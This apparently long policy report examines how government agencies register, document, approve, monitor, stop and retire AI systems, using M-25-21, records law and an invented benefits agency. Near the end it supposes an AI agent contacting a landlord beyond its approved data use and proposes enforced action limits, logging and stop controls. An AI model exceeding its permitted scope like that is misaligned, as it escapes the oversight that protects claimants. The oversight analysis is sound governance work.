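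Information can also disappear from a register. When Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline, Customs and Border Protection had erased its risk management answers for a traveller identity tool that it no longer classed as high-impact. ICE had removed every safeguard field for a licence plate reader, though these had only ever been marked "in-progress". The department had also deleted its entry for an assistant that had helped airport security staff answer the public since December 2024. Someone who saw only the July version would not know that any of this information had been listed. These details come from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), in which Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology nevertheless credits the department for revising its inventory during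 the year. At least one correction was useful, since it revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, though the January version had listed it as not yet deployed.

Register entries still matter after a system is retired. This year ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", a tool it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Some of those people may still have open cases, and a lawyer who asks about a score from 2021 needs both the register entry and the files behind it.

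An agency may have good reasons to withhold an entry from its public register, but it should still keep that entry internally. An earlier audit by Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 use cases on the department's internal list that the department had left off its public list without a formal justification. The auditors could count these omissions only because the department had an internal list to compare with the public one.

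### The records behind each entry

Even a perfect register entry is only a summary, so an investigator will also need the underlying records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as risk assessments and test results, from records the system produces, such as logs of what it did. An agency needs to keep both, because records about the system show only what was supposed to happen, and logs show what did happen but not why anyone thought it acceptable.

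For the invented agency's model, the minimum would be something like this:

| Record | What it should contain | What someone could work out from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for approval | The expected error rate, the options rejected, any objections, who signed | Whether the reasons still hold |
| Model version | A version number and the dates it ran | Which model scored a given claim |
| Tests | The data used, where it came from, the results, what nobody tested | Whether a fault was foreseeable |
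| Changes | Each new threshold, supplier update or instruction to staff, with the reason | What was different in the month things went wrong |
| Inputs and outputs | The data the model received for each claim, the score and the threshold | Why the model flagged this person |
| Overrides | When an officer disagreed with a flag, and why | Whether review officers had noticed a pattern |
| Complaints | What the claimant said was wrong and what the agency did | Who else may have the same problem |

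The table should include changes because the most damaging ones may not look technical. For example, a new instruction in the manual to stop payment on every flagged claim would not change any code, so it would not appear in the software team's change log.

Reasons for approval are the easiest to write badly. The inquiry into the rocket failure that Kroll describes found that a routine kept running after lift-off, when it served no purpose, in case the launch was briefly delayed. The board concluded that this "was not analysed or fully understood" when engineers allowed it. A note of the reason would have helped a later engineer only if it also showed what nobody had checked. Test records have similar gaps. In a 2024 review of a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information, GAO found that the department had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool.

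Investigators also need to be able to match one record to another. If the claim file has a claim number but no scoring date, and the change log has dates but no version numbers, an investigator can't tell which version of the model scored the claim. Every log entry should therefore include the claim number, the time and the model version.

### When AI material becomes a federal record

The records an agency should keep differ from those the law requires it to keep. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and procedures. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees the act, explained how it applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). The guidance covers only records law and sets no policy on privacy, security or disclosure in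 lawsuits.

It starts from the statutory definition. Recorded information is a federal record if an agency made or received it in the course of public business, and also preserved it or ought to preserve it as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it. Using an AI platform does not create a record by itself. What counts is what happens next, and the National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they:

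- used the material in official business;
- relied on it in making a decision;
- circulated it to others;
- integrated it into their systems;
- had control over it;
- must keep it to meet a business or legal obligation.

A prompt, the text a user types into an AI tool, is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and either sends it to colleagues or uses it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. The tool's output is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and the agency uses it for official business. Search results that nobody acts on are probably not records.

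An audit trail, meaning a log of what users asked and what came back, is usually not a federal record at first. In one of the Archives' examples, an employee researching a paper switches on the trail in case she wants to look back at her early questions. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the material, so it is probably not a record. In the other example, an agency keeps a trail of everything its staff do on its AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee of misuse, captures that person's trail and uses it in an investigation, the captured trail becomes a federal record.

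The Archives counts information as "received" when the agency has accepted or collected it. Text that an outside service such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains is "not necessarily" received until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

If the West Midlands case had happened under American law, the email that passed on the Copilot result and the plan that used it would almost certainly have been records. The prompt might not have been, if it stayed on the platform. Yet an investigator would want the prompt most, because it would show whether the intelligence manager asked a neutral question or set out to find trouble at past matches.

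A trail becomes a record when an agency captures it to investigate something, but the platform may delete it before anyone is suspicious. The guidance partly addresses this problem. Material can be a record because it is "appropriate for preservation", even if the agency has no policy for keeping it, and agencies' policies must both help officials' successors to act and protect the rights of people whom the government affects. An agency that stopped someone's benefit because of a chat would have trouble reconciling its failure to save that chat with either aim.

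Each agency still decides for itself what counts as a record, so an agency whose conduct may later be questioned is the first to judge what to keep as evidence. The simplest precaution is for the software to copy the prompt and output into the case file whenever an officer uses a chat tool on a case, whether or not the officer thinks they matter.

The scores from a model like the invented agency's are more clearly records, since they arrive in the agency's own database and staff act on them. The model itself may not be covered by records law. Commercial software is a federal record only if the agency has modified it so heavily that the code is unique, so an American agency would not have to keep last year's version of a model it had bought.

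### When the agency may destroy it

An agency can delete material that is not a record at any time, but it can destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two kinds of AI record need only be kept briefly. A transitory record, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation, can be destroyed as soon as it has served its purpose. An intermediary record, which is used to create a later record, can be destroyed once the later record exists, according to the guidance.

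That summary of intermediary records leaves out an important condition. The schedule, as reproduced in the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), covers only records that exist solely to create another record and are not needed to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An official who read only the guidance might delete a model's score once the officer had written the decision letter. The schedule does not allow this if the score prompted the case.

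For everything else, the use of AI makes little difference. An email drafted with AI falls under the schedule for emails, and a report under the schedule for reports. General schedules already cover contracts, system tests, maintenance, audits and manuals. They do not yet cover an agency's AI policies or data kept only to train a model, so an agency needs its own schedule before it can destroy those.

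### An appeal after fourteen months

In March, the invented agency's model flags a woman's claim, payment stops, and an officer decides that she has undeclared earnings. The agency keeps the model's logs for six months, so it deletes those for her claim in September. It sends its demand for repayment to an old address. She learns of the debt the following spring, when the agency starts taking money from her benefit. She appeals in May, fourteen months after the flag and eight months after the logs were deleted.

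The agency still has its letter, her payment history and the officer's note, which reads "earnings above declared amount". It no longer has the score, the wage figure the model received or any record of which version was running.

She has payslips for 600 dollars a week. If her employer's payroll software had sent four weeks' pay in the field for one week, the log would have contained a weekly wage of 2,400 dollars, and a clerk could have settled the appeal in an afternoon. The agency runs her claim through the model again and gets a low score. But since March of the previous year, the supplier has updated the model twice and the employer has corrected its data, so the new score doesn't show what happened then.

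She may well win her appeal anyway, because the panel can believe her payslips. The agency loses more than she does, because it cannot explain why it was wrong or search the old logs for other workers with the same employer, some of whom may be quietly repaying money they never owed.

This deletion would have been hard to defend under the American schedules. The score was more than an intermediary record, because it started a decision about her money and was evidence of how the agency made that decision. It was not transitory either, since she still had a legal interest in it. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and an agency could easily mistake that minimum for a recommended period.

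A fixed deadline for destroying records is safe only if someone has already moved the evidence of decisions somewhere else. In August 2026 the Energy Department replaced its flexible rule for intermediary records with destruction at 180 days. For paper originals, the period starts on the day staff verify the electronic copy. The Department of Energy's *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023), updated that month, explains that the change was made to set a clear and uniform timeframe. Software can also apply a fixed deadline automatically, and old personal data does not pile up while staff wonder whether they might need it.

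The invented agency should copy the log entry for each flagged claim into the claim file on the day the claim is flagged. It should keep that file for as long as the claimant can appeal or the agency can collect the debt, whichever is longer, plus some months. If someone complains or suspects a fault, the agency should suspend deletion for every claim that might be affected.

### How record-keeping changes the work

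Keeping good logs changes how an office works. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for whoever holds it to account, which has effects of its own. They adapt the idea from Philip Agre, who described in the 1990s how companies reorganised work so that computers could track it. In his account, people first break an activity into units, then define how the units may fit together, make staff work that way, install the means of recording the activity, and finally analyse the results and adjust the system.

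Their example is office attendance. Some employers count how often staff tap their badges at the door, and some staff respond by tapping in and going home, a practice called "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, so badges also had to record departures.

Chappidi and colleagues looked for such effects around algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, an online survey platform, and selected the first 100 who reported working with or managing these systems. Those 100 came from 21 countries and worked in fields such as commerce, professional services and finance. Most had no more than five years' experience.

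Eighty-seven percent of respondents said their organisation logged information about its system automatically, and 47 percent said it also kept some records by hand. The main reason, given by 74 percent, was to monitor or improve performance. Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documenting their work.

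Twenty-three respondents had seen employees push back against the records or evade them. In the most worrying account, people made "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversed the changes after the audit, so an auditor would have examined records that were complete and tidy but false.

These figures don't measure how often this happens in government, because the respondents were volunteers on a survey site, mostly early in their careers, describing their own workplaces. The survey is better evidence that such behaviour exists than of how common it is, and the same caution applies to the positive answers as to the alarming ones.

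The invented agency could produce the same effect by accident if officers had to complete a six-minute form explaining why the model was wrong each time they cleared a flagged claim, but could uphold a flag with one click. Clearing the 8,000 claims in the invented example would then take 800 hours, a tenth of the five officers' combined working year. A tired officer with a doubtful file would have a small but constant reason to uphold the flag, so the agency's way of recording overrides would also discourage them.

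The form should therefore be short, and the same length for both decisions. A log that records every edit would reveal the changes made before an audit. It would not stop an officer from typing "reviewed, no issues" on every file, so someone also has to read a sample.

### A new kind of administrative record

When an American court reviews an agency's decision, it normally works from the administrative record, the material the agency had when it decided. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, argues that this record needs a new part for AI. In his account of the history of American administrative law, government repeatedly took on more complex tasks and became harder for courts, Congress and the public to follow. He wants a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and who was responsible for it.

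He proposes a Model and System Dossier for each AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A second rule would specify when an update changes a system so much that it amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The agency would then have to go through a legal process before using the updated system. Courts would practise "deference to audit", meaning that a judge would check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of trusting the agency's expertise.

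The dossier would supply much of what the Homeland Security inventory lacks. An agency in ICE's position could hardly fill in the evaluation section by saying that it does not evaluate the models. The rule on updates would also help successors by requiring someone to record what changed and why it did or didn't matter.

It is riskier for judges to defer to an audit. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, so an audit that compared its calculations with its specification could have found nothing wrong. A judge who deferred to that audit would have protected an unlawful scheme. To justify deference, an audit would have to cover the legal basis and what happens to people after the software runs, and someone other than the agency should set its standards.

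The dossier also describes a system only in general, so the woman who appealed after fourteen months would need a log entry for her own case as well. An explanation written by the AI itself is not a substitute for that entry. It may be a plausible account of the decision without matching how the model reached its output, and an agency should file it as an output like any other.

Caputo accepts that keeping records adds to the burden of accumulated procedure, which he calls a "scrutability tax". His example is a recent change to the American air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble to what the law describes as a concise statement. Agencies write much of this documentation to keep courts from overturning their decisions. He expects audits to reduce the burden, because one evaluation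 of a system can support many thousands of decisions. That is plausible for a benefits model that changes twice a year, but less so for a tool that its supplier updates every few weeks.

### Paying for the records

Storage is the smallest cost for a model that only produces scores. If the log entry for each claim took 20 kilobytes, the invented agency's 500,000 claims would fill 10 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Chat transcripts and recordings take more space, but the larger expense is staff to keep the files secure, find the right one and remove other people's details before releasing it.

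Privacy is a harder problem, because those 10 gigabytes would hold the wages and family circumstances of everyone who claimed. In the invented figures, the model did not flag 490,000 of the claims. The agency could keep full records for the 10,000 flagged claims and for a random sample of perhaps 5,000 others, and delete the rest early. It needs the sample to estimate how many overpayments the model misses and whether it flags some groups of people more than others.

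Staff have privacy interests too. A log of overrides also records each officer's judgement, and a manager might use it to find someone to blame. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, only 18 percent of respondents agreed that reuse of the data for other purposes was a concern. The invented agency could show line managers only totals but let the head of monitoring see individual patterns, since an officer who upholds every flag is a problem.

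Defensive paperwork is the burden most likely to grow, because officials tend to add a form after each scandal and nobody gets credit for abolishing one. If the agency has to cut its record-keeping, it should start with the entries staff must type and leave the automatic logs alone. Saving two minutes on each of the 10,000 reviews in the hypothetical example would give officers back about 330 hours a year for reading files.

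## Approving, monitoring and stopping a system

An agency opens its file on a system when somebody proposes using it. Suppose the invented agency's head of payments has just suggested buying the model. The agency must first decide how closely to examine the proposal. The United States, Canada and the EU all sort systems into categories for this purpose, and a system in a low category can skip most checks.

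### Classifying the proposal

In the United States, AI counts as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. Vought adds that a system can meet this test whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the involvement of the review officers does not by itself exempt it.

The hypothetical agency should treat the model as high-impact unless payments continue during the review, because if a payment stops before an officer opens the file, the model's flag is the only reason it stopped.

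Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the test makes little technical sense. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she says that most risky systems inform a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to tell whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. She says it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process.

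The Government of Canada says the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts their answers into an impact level from I to IV. The directive requires the senior official responsible for the programme to publish the result before the system goes into production, and to update it if the system's functions or scope change.

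A system at a higher level must meet stricter requirements and may need approval from a higher authority. In an early draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System*, a level I system needed no special approval, levels II and III went to a government-wide technical review board, and level IV also needed authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Graded levels avoid the American problem, in which a system gets all the safeguards or none depending on one disputed phrase. But the officials who want the system also answer the questionnaire, and they could avoid a harder approval by answering optimistically. Publishing the results gives outsiders a chance to object.

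The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Its high-risk purposes include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. A system used for one of these purposes can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, but not if it profiles people. A model that scores claimants on their earnings and circumstances almost certainly profiles them.

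A public body that uses a high-risk system will have to register that use in an EU database, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. Before first use, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, covering who the system will affect, how it could harm them and how they can complain. The body must send the results to the national regulator. If it later has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

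An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this group includes systems governing access to essential services. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. The delay applies to the bodies that use systems as well as the companies that supply them, and gives a committee time to finish the technical standards, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. A European counterpart of the invented agency could assess the effect on claimants' rights now, but the Act will not require it to before December 2027.

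### From testing to appeal

Once an American agency accepts that a system is high-impact, M-25-21 requires a series of safeguards, starting with tests that reflect what the agency expects to happen in real use. Suppliers often refuse to open up their models, in which case the agency must query the system and observe its outputs, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. The invented agency could run the model on old claims whose outcomes it knows. It should withhold some of those claims from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to pass. Old claims are also a biased sample, because the agency knows the outcome only where somebody chose to investigate.

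The impact assessment comes next. It must state the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, describe the data and its quality, and set out the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also include the costs and a schedule for reassessment. The comparison with the existing process matters most for the invented model. If officers who checked 10,000 claims at random would find 500 overpayments, a model that finds 2,000 is four times as good. If they would find 1,900, it is hardly worth buying. (All these figures are invented.)

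The independent review and the signed risk acceptance come next. The reviewer can easily miss a danger that the assessment doesn't cover. At the invented agency, the instruction to stop payment on every flagged claim is in the staff manual, so the reviewer should ask for the manual too.

After the system goes live, the agency must keep testing it and have people review it periodically. Vought wants this monitoring to catch unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or in how staff use it. Its operators need regular training specific to the system. The most useful thing to teach the invented review officers would be that four in five flags are wrong, which their managers may not have told them.

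The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. A good fail-safe for the invented agency would restore payment automatically if no officer has opened the file within five days. This would protect claimants even when officers are overwhelmed.

People affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency can use an existing appeals process, but should avoid burdening people unnecessarily. It must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

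Many of these duties have qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate", so the agency itself decides when they apply. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, marked the appeal process for a screening tool called Answer Engine as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, telling FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or losing the freedom to travel.

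### Waivers and pilots

An agency can lawfully run a high-impact system without one of the safeguards if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. If the invented agency had to pay emergency grants within days of a flood and used a model to sort the applications, a month-long independent review of that model might qualify for a waiver. The same review of the overpayment model would not qualify, because the agency can process claims without that model.

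The officer has to confirm each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Few officers seem to have granted any. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agency compliance plans, of which 17 described a waiver process and none mentioned an approved waiver. In April 2026 FedScoop found that the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

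One likely reason for the shortage is that reclassifying a system is easier than waiving its safeguards. A waiver lifts only particular safeguards from a system that stays high-impact, and it lapses unless the officer confirms it each year. A written finding that the system is not high-impact lifts all the safeguards, and M-25-21 does not require annual confirmation. OMB's 2025 inventory lists 110 systems that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not.

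Agencies can also avoid the full safeguards by classing a system as a pilot. M-25-21 requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration, but sets no maximum for either. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must let people opt in or out where possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. In July 2026 ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status without giving a reason, although FedScoop reported that the tool had been operational since September 2025. The Coast Guard had listed a tool for spotting people in distress at sea as a pilot when it had been in operation since September 2024.

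A pilot also has to be large enough for the agency to learn something from it. Suppose the invented agency tried the model for three months in a region that handles 50,000 claims a year. The model would flag about 250 claims, of which about 50 would be overpaid if the true rate were 20 percent. With so few flags, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 15 to 25 percent by chance. The agency could learn whether the software worked and whether officers understood it, but not whether the model met a precise target. It could not sensibly let claimants opt out, because anyone hiding income would do so. It could protect claimants by continuing all payments during the trial and setting a date when the model switches off unless somebody approves its further use.

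### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document the safeguards for each high-impact system or safely stop using it. Journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports very mixed results.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

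Other agencies' statements did not quite match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review. The State Department had retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for its other two. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements.

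The EPA reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same for its only two deployed high-impact uses, both involving Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that excuse, because the department had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that similar requirements had existed since March 2024, under the previous administration.

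When Homeland Security did publish an update in July, most of its high-impact entries had their risk sections filled in. Anex-Ries asked what had happened since April to the systems that had previously lacked this information. M-25-21 required agencies to stop using any system that did not comply by the deadline. A system might have complied all along without the department saying so, but the public could not check.

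Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in OMB's official count for 2025, according to Government Executive. Its 90 deployed uses were therefore less than half of its total. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, shows that Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses of any department, 447, and classed two as high-impact. The Small Business Administration, whose Palantir pilot was missing from its inventory, reported no high-impact uses.

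In the register, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 systems and testing in progress for 82, and left the answer blank for 318. Only 16 had an established appeal process. Agencies may have tested some of the systems for which they left the answer blank, and the 445 include systems not yet in use, which did not need every safeguard. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact ones lacked some required information. Brookings published that figure on 15 April, so it may not include answers that agencies added around the deadline.

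### Why agencies reclassify systems

The deadline made officials look closely at each system, some for the first time, and a careful review will turn up real labelling mistakes. An assistant that helps laboratory staff write emails, for example, probably should not carry the same high-impact label as a tool that reads breast scans. An agency that removes the label just before the deadline may therefore be correcting a mistake, even though it looks as if it is dodging the rules.

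The rule had also changed. The Biden administration's categories covered AI that controlled or "significantly influence[d]" outcomes, and the high-impact category replaced that wording with "principal basis". A system that influences decisions without being a main reason for them could fall outside the new category even if every official acted honestly.

Brookings found little sign that agencies had dropped risk labels on a large scale. It matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried the older risk labels, 175, or 85 percent, kept an equivalent one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight. But the downgrades included nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, among them tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave the reason that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

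That reason often rests on a misreading. The test in M-25-21 is whether the output is *a* principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have several. Yet agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision, Anex-Ries says in Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). By that reasoning, the invented agency could exempt a model that stopped 8,000 sound payments, since an officer would eventually look at each one.

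Homeland Security's entries include both good and bad examples. The department downgraded a visa database, stating in writing that the tool serves as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That reason is open to dispute, since immigration officers use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud, but stating it allows others to challenge it. The department gave no reason for downgrading the traveller identity tool whose earlier safeguard answers it erased. It also moved Answer Engine up to high-impact, which suggests that it was not interested only in avoiding work.

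Most agencies seem to have kept the label on the systems that warranted it, but a minority of downgrades deserve suspicion until someone explains them. An honest agency can help explain them by publishing the reason for each downgrade, leaving its earlier answers about safeguards in place, and reporting how often staff reject the system's output. If officers at the invented agency accepted 98 percent of the model's flags, the claim that the flags were only a minor factor would not be credible.

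### The hiring memo

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that many hiring tools are generally not high-impact. OPM's blog post *Hey Siri hire a federal employee* says that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the standard while taking an average of 87 days to hire someone. ICE may have been one of the cautious agencies, since it had labelled its résumé screening tool high-impact before retiring it this year.

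OPM's memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) covers tools that draft job announcements, screen résumés and rank candidates. In OPM's view, a tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. The agency must treat the tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve whatever it produces, or if their written reasons merely repeat the AI's.

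Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the treatment of tools that assess individual applicants. He argued that a tool's summary and recommendation will probably have a large effect on who gets the job, and that even so the agency may not have to test the tool.

The memo's condition is stricter than it first looks. If an official has 400 applications and reads only the 20 that the AI ranked highest, the ranking has decided the other 380, because nobody has independently reviewed them. OPM asks agencies to take particular care with results that would remove someone from consideration, and to check accuracy by sampling.

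Exempting a tool because people review its output well is somewhat circular. An agency would find out whether they do through testing and monitoring, and the exemption removes the duty to do either. OPM's model wording partly fixes this by requiring an agency to revisit its finding if audits show that the reviews are not working. An agency that relies on the memo should therefore run those audits before it claims the exemption.

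OPM's reasoning would not exempt the invented agency's model. Under the memo, delaying a final job offer affects access to employment, so an official must check a flag against source documents before acting on it. Delaying a benefit payment affects a claimant at least as much.

### A rule for stopping the model

M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but leaves them to define that level. The invented agency could define it when approving its model, by requiring that the model be stopped if fewer than 15 percent of the claims flagged in a month prove to be overpaid.

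For two years it performs steadily. Then the supplier installs an update that makes the model flag many more claims, with these invented results over a full year:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Confirmed overpayments | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 20% | 12% |
| Wrong flags | 8,000 | 13,200 |
| Officer time for each flag | 48 minutes | 32 minutes |

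The updated model finds 200 fewer overpayments and wrongly flags 5,200 more people, which leaves the same five officers a third less time for each file. Without a rule, the head of payments might still defend it, because 1,800 overpayments is a respectable number and the supplier calls the update an improvement. But only 12 percent of the people it flags were overpaid, which is clearly below the trigger.

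The 15 percent threshold reflects a judgement about how much error is acceptable. If 20 percent of the invented model's flags are correct, it wrongly flags four people for every overpayment it finds. At 15 percent it wrongly flags between five and six, and at 12 percent more than seven. Somebody has to choose the threshold before the model starts running, because afterwards there will always be a reason to tolerate slightly more error.

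The agency should check the figures more than once a year, and at these invented volumes a monthly check would work well. If the true rate were still 20 percent, a month's result would almost never fall below 15 percent by chance. If the true rate had dropped to 12 percent, the result would be below 15 percent almost every month. A weekly check would be quicker but less reliable. It would raise about two false alarms a year if the rate were still 20 percent, and would miss a drop to 12 percent in about one week in twenty.

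Even a monthly check has a delay, because officers need about three weeks to finish their reviews. The number of flags gives an earlier warning, because it would jump from roughly 190 a week to 290 as soon as the update was installed. The agency should therefore also require the technical adviser to investigate whenever weekly flags rise by more than, say, a third.

To apply the rule, the head of monitoring needs several kinds of data:

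- the date of each flag and the version of the model that produced it;
- the result of each review, corrected if the claimant later wins an appeal;
- a second opinion on a random sample of reviewed files;
- a random sample of claims that the model did not flag.

With the date and version, the agency can compare flags made before and after the update. If it instead counted overpayments by the month officers confirmed them, the old model's results would hide the new model's faults for several weeks.

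The second opinions are necessary because officers' mistakes affect the rate. An officer with 32 minutes may miss a real overpayment, which makes the model look worse than it is. Hurriedly upholding a wrong flag is more dangerous because it makes the model look better, and enough of those errors could keep a failing model above 15 percent.

A sample of unflagged claims helps to explain a fall in the confirmed rate. If employers started reporting wages more accurately and overpayments became rarer across all claims, the rate would drop even though nothing was wrong with the model. If the sample showed that overpayments were as common as before, the model would be the more likely cause. The agency should stop suspending payments while it investigates, because people wrongly flagged suffer the same loss whatever the explanation.

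The heads of payments and monitoring already have the power to stop the model, but to act on the data they also need a tested way to disconnect it without interrupting the payment system. They need authority to restore payments to everyone whose claim is waiting for review, since switching off the model only prevents new flags. If the contract allows it, the agency can return to the previous version instead of going without a model.

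At the invented rate for the updated model, the agency would forgo about 150 confirmed overpayments for each month of a pause, though officers could use the time to check claims at random. The chief executive should allow a restart only after the new and old versions have scored the same recent claims and officers have reviewed the differences.

Ideally, that comparison would have happened before the update. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to set out when a "significant modification" calls for a new assessment. The term covers any change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and an update that raises flags by 50 percent surely qualifies. Canada likewise requires an updated impact assessment after a significant modification. The stopping rule is for updates that nobody recognised as significant, or that the supplier installed without telling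 anyone.

### Retiring the model

FedScoop reported that agencies had retired about 9 percent of the AI uses in the federal inventory for 2025. The invented agency will eventually retire its model too, perhaps because a better one exists or because the stopping rule has paused it too often.

On the model's last day in use, some claims it flagged will still be waiting for review. The agency should either finish those reviews quickly or drop them, and resume the payments in the meantime. It should also find out where else the scores have gone. If another office has copied them into a list of "high-risk" claimants, the model will go on affecting people after its retirement. The use case needs an owner until every appeal is over and every resulting debt is settled, and the owner should be able to access the logs without the supplier's help.

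### Agents and one-off approvals

All of these procedures assume that a system stays much the same between approvals. This is roughly true of a model that scores claims and changes twice a year, but much less true of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal one. Their organisations mostly supervised digital projects through separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when they started a new project, used a new kind of data or moved from a prototype to wider use. The organisations generally did not treat oversight as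 a continuing task after approval.

Agents strain this arrangement because they produce so many events. Suppose the invented agency bought an agent that read a flagged claim, searched payroll records, emailed the employer and drafted a decision. On one claim, it might contact a landlord because the employer had not answered. The data protection unit would then have to decide whether this was a new use of personal data that it should have approved. If the agent handled 10,000 claims a year and even one in a hundred raised such a question, the unit would get about two a week, and each might take longer to answer than the claim took to process.

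Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. Staff who know benefits law are more likely than a distant compliance unit to notice that an agent has misread a rule. The interviewees also described relations with compliance units as adversarial, and some teams cut back their projects before showing them to the unit. Interviewees whose teams included compliance experts from the start reported smoother projects.

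The evidence is thin, because six interviews in one country cannot establish how common these problems are. All six officials had also taken a course on AI in government that one of the researchers coordinated, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. They described existing oversight of digital projects, and the researchers inferred how well it would work for agents. Still, the basic mismatch between occasional approvals and agents' constant activity does not depend on the sample.

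The invented agency could approve limits on what the AI agent may do rather than try to foresee each action. It might let the agent read payroll records and draft letters, but require an officer's consent before the agent contacts anyone outside the agency or changes a payment. The software should enforce those limits, log every action and let any review officer stop the agent's work on a claim. The head of monitoring would look for patterns across claims, such as a sudden rise in requests to contact landlords.

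Monitoring a system still requires staff. The German officials said that workloads were already high, that digital skills were scarce outside specialist units, and that staff saw overseeing imperfect tools as an extra burden. If the invented agency justified buying the agent by planning to cut two of its five review officers, it would be removing the people it needed to supervise the agent.

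## Keeping responsibility when a supplier runs the system

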